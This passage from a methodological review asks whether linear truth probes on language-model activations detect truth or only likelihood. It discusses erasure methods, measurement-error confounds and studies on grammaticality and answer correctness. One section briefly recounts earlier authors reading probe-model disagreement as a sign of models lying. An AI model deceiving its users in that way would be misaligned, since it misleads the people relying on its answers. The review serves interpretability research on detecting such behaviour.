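In the middle column, the probe hardly distinguishes ordinary truths from ordinary falsehoods, and it scores unlikely truths far above likely ones. It would do very well on a reversed set, but with noise it would do little better than chance on ordinary statements. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary statements would conclude that the original probe had tracked likelihood, even though the activations contain a good truth component.

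The approach in the right-hand column avoids this by fitting the erasure on text in which likelihood is unrelated to truth, then applying the fitted map to factual statements. Marks and Tegmark's likely and unlikely passages are one possible source of such text.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a method that erases one property while preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label, here truth. SPLINCE would not fix the middle column, because any score uncorrelated with l must still have the form t − 0.95·l. Preserving the covariance with truth could only magnify that score.

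Erasing many measures of likelihood at once also risks removing other information. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an example in which the concept to erase has as many independent dimensions as the representation, and exact erasure removes everything, including features only weakly correlated with the concept. Erasing a single log-probability removes only one dimension, but erasing a long list of text statistics could also remove the information about truth.

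Linear erasure can also leave information about likelihood in the activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a nonlinear classifier may still recover the erased property, and that equal group averages do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Before claiming that likelihood is gone, a researcher should therefore test whether a small neural network can recover it from the activations after erasure, particularly if the truth probe is nonlinear.

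### When the measure of likelihood is imperfect

All these controls remove likelihood only to the extent that the researcher's measure captures it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how much of a confound's effect can remain when its measure is noisy. In their simulated data, ice cream sales correlate with swimming pool deaths at 0.49 over 120 summer days, because both rise with temperature. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, which is statistically significant but spurious. They set the reliability of the ratings to 0.40, meaning that 40% of the variance in the ratings reflects real temperature. A spurious result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

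Larger samples make this worse, because they make a small leftover correlation statistically significant. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 observations, a reliability of 0.80 and fairly weak underlying correlations of 0.2, the false-positive rate is 25%, compared with 5% for a sound test.

A sentence's total log-probability can be a noisy measure of whatever the probe responds to, such as a surprising final word, even though software computes the total almost exactly.

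Even a reliable measure of likelihood may not remove all of its influence when used as a control. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that likelihood in the relevant sense correlates with truth at 0.90. A probe detects only this likelihood, with some error, and its score correlates with it at 0.95. The researcher's log-probability also correlates with it at 0.95, with independent errors, which is a reliability of 0.90. The score and the log-probability then each correlate with truth at 0.855 and with each other at about 0.90. The partial correlation between the score and truth, controlling for log-probability, is 0.37, which is higher than the 0.33 in the earlier example even though this probe has no truth component.

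It helps to report the result under several measures of likelihood and to follow Westfall and Yarkoni's recommendation to model measurement error explicitly. Researchers can also check informally whether the partial correlation keeps falling as the measures improve. If it does, part of the remaining signal probably reflects likelihood too.

### When log-probability depends on truth

Regressing out log-probability can also cause the opposite error, removing some of the truth signal. A model may assign a sentence a high probability partly because it represents the sentence as true, as in the account by Ravfogel and colleagues. Log-probability is then a consequence of what the probe is meant to detect.

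The invented numbers from the ice cream discussion all fit this case too. Here the model's internal judgement of truth, rather than "likelihood in the relevant sense", drives both the probe's score and the log-probability. The probe is now an excellent detector of that judgement, and the control has wrongly cut the probe's correlation with truth from 0.855 to 0.37. No calculation on these correlations can show whether likelihood or the model's judgement is the common cause.

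The controlled result can be treated as a lower bound only if likelihood is measured without error. Removing too much can only make a truth probe look worse, but measurement error can make it look better. In the previous example, a measure with a reliability of 0.90 could still leave a large spurious correlation. Both errors may affect the same partial correlation, and there is no way to tell which is larger.

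A better reply is to vary likelihood in ways unrelated to the model's judgement, such as a typing error, a rarer name for the same city, or examples of wrong answers earlier in the prompt. A researcher could place one true statement in twenty contexts and regress the probe's score on the statement's log-probability. The statement is true in every context, so the slope estimates how sensitive the probe is to likelihood, unconfounded by truth. The work on misleading contexts showed that a context can also change how the model represents truth, so several kinds of variation would be safer than one.

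### Early comparisons of probes and probabilities

Researchers compared truth probes with output probabilities before they began to control for those probabilities. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) studied cases where a model gives a wrong answer a high probability but a linear probe on its activations picks the right one. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while the probe favours "no". Some earlier authors had taken such cases as signs of something like lying.

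Liu and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models that were small and old even then. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-J, where the combined method is a weighted average of the model's and the probe's probabilities:

| Dataset | Model's probabilities | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
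| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Most disagreements between the probe and the model occurred when at least one of them was uncertain. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration: their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

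The gain on SciQ from combining the probe with the output probabilities suggests that they contain partly different information. The information specific to the probe need not be about truth, however. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any, and on CREAK the model's answers were at chance. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results there. If so, their measure of the model's preference was poor, and the 20-point gap is weak evidence that the probe captures more than likelihood.

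### Studies that applied the controls

No published study seems to have tested a truth probe on true and false statements matched for log-probability, or reported the partial correlation between a probe's scores and truth, controlling for log-probability. This is based on a short search, which could easily have missed one. The closest evidence comes from studies with related targets.

Lu compared correctness with a model's judgement of its own answers, and removed log-probability and token count from the probe scores. Across the eight transfers between maths and films, the self-judgement direction predicted self-judgement better than the correctness direction predicted correctness. The gap in AUROC was 0.138 to 0.761 before the adjustment and 0.180 to 0.751 after it. On multiple-choice questions, 15 of 16 gaps remained positive after a similar adjustment. Likelihood as Lu measured it therefore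 doesn't explain why the directions followed self-judgement.

For free-form answers, however, Lu averaged the log-probability over the whole response, including the written reasoning in maths, and read the activations at the final answer. An average over up to 384 tokens is a weak measure of how probable the answer itself was. The control for multiple-choice questions is more convincing because it used the log-probability of the chosen option.

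### Grammaticality and log-probability

The most thorough set of measurements concerns grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies and tested them on three standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes separated these sentences better than log-probability did in all six base models. Three further results bear on whether the probes were detecting likelihood:

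| Measurement | Result across the six models |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between probe score and log-probability | 0.09 to 0.47 |
| Effect of adding log-probability to the probe's input | No consistent improvement |
| Share of variance in log-probability that the last token's activations predict (R²) | 0.51 to 0.68 |

Likelihood was therefore easy to read from the activations, yet the probe scores were only weakly related to it. The middle row is less informative than it looks because it measures what log-probability adds to activations, whereas conditional probing measures what activations add to log-probability. Since the activations already contain much of the log-probability, adding it would hardly help even a probe that relied on it.

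The weak correlations are not decisive either, because the probes could in principle have been responding to local surprise, such as the drop in log-probability at a grammatical error. In the earlier example, where the error lowers log-probability by 5, a detector that responded only to that drop would correlate with total log-probability at just 0.24, because most of the variation in the total comes from differences in message.

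A fourth result makes it unlikely that the probes are just detecting surprising words. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, the probes did worse than log-probability. A detector of surprising words should have done well, since the implausible sentence usually contains one. This test holds grammaticality constant and varies likelihood, which is simpler than any regression. The equivalent for a truth probe would use pairs of true statements with different log-probabilities. A probe unaffected by likelihood should score the more probable statement higher only half the time.

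### What activations add to token confidence

Kirin applied conditional probing to a different question, whether a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped": it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin read the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not stated an answer by that point. The baseline was token confidence, measured as the average and lowest log-probability of those 48 tokens.

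On the first set of puzzles, the activations had an AUROC of 0.758 and token confidence had 0.515, a gain of 0.243. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, the gain over token confidence was 0.153. When Kirin added facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the length of the proof and the number of rules, the gain fell to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). Puzzle difficulty predicted much of what the activations seemed to add to log-probability, although the method for combining features also changed between the two comparisons.

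Comparing a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle removes difficulty as a confounder. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline that used token confidence and puzzle features. So the activations contained information beyond both confounders. But a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the probe may have been picking up information visible in the text. On school maths problems and on a second version of the model, the intervals for the same comparison included chance.

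In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found a similarly small gain in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe that read the model's activations before the first word of an answer predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than a classifier that used only features of the question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Kazei subtracted the question-only baseline instead of including it in the probe, so by Hewitt and colleagues' argument, the small figures might understate what the activations add.

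Neither study provides much evidence about datasets where log-probability predicts truth nearly perfectly. In Kirin's first experiment, token confidence barely predicted correctness, so controlling for it removed almost nothing.
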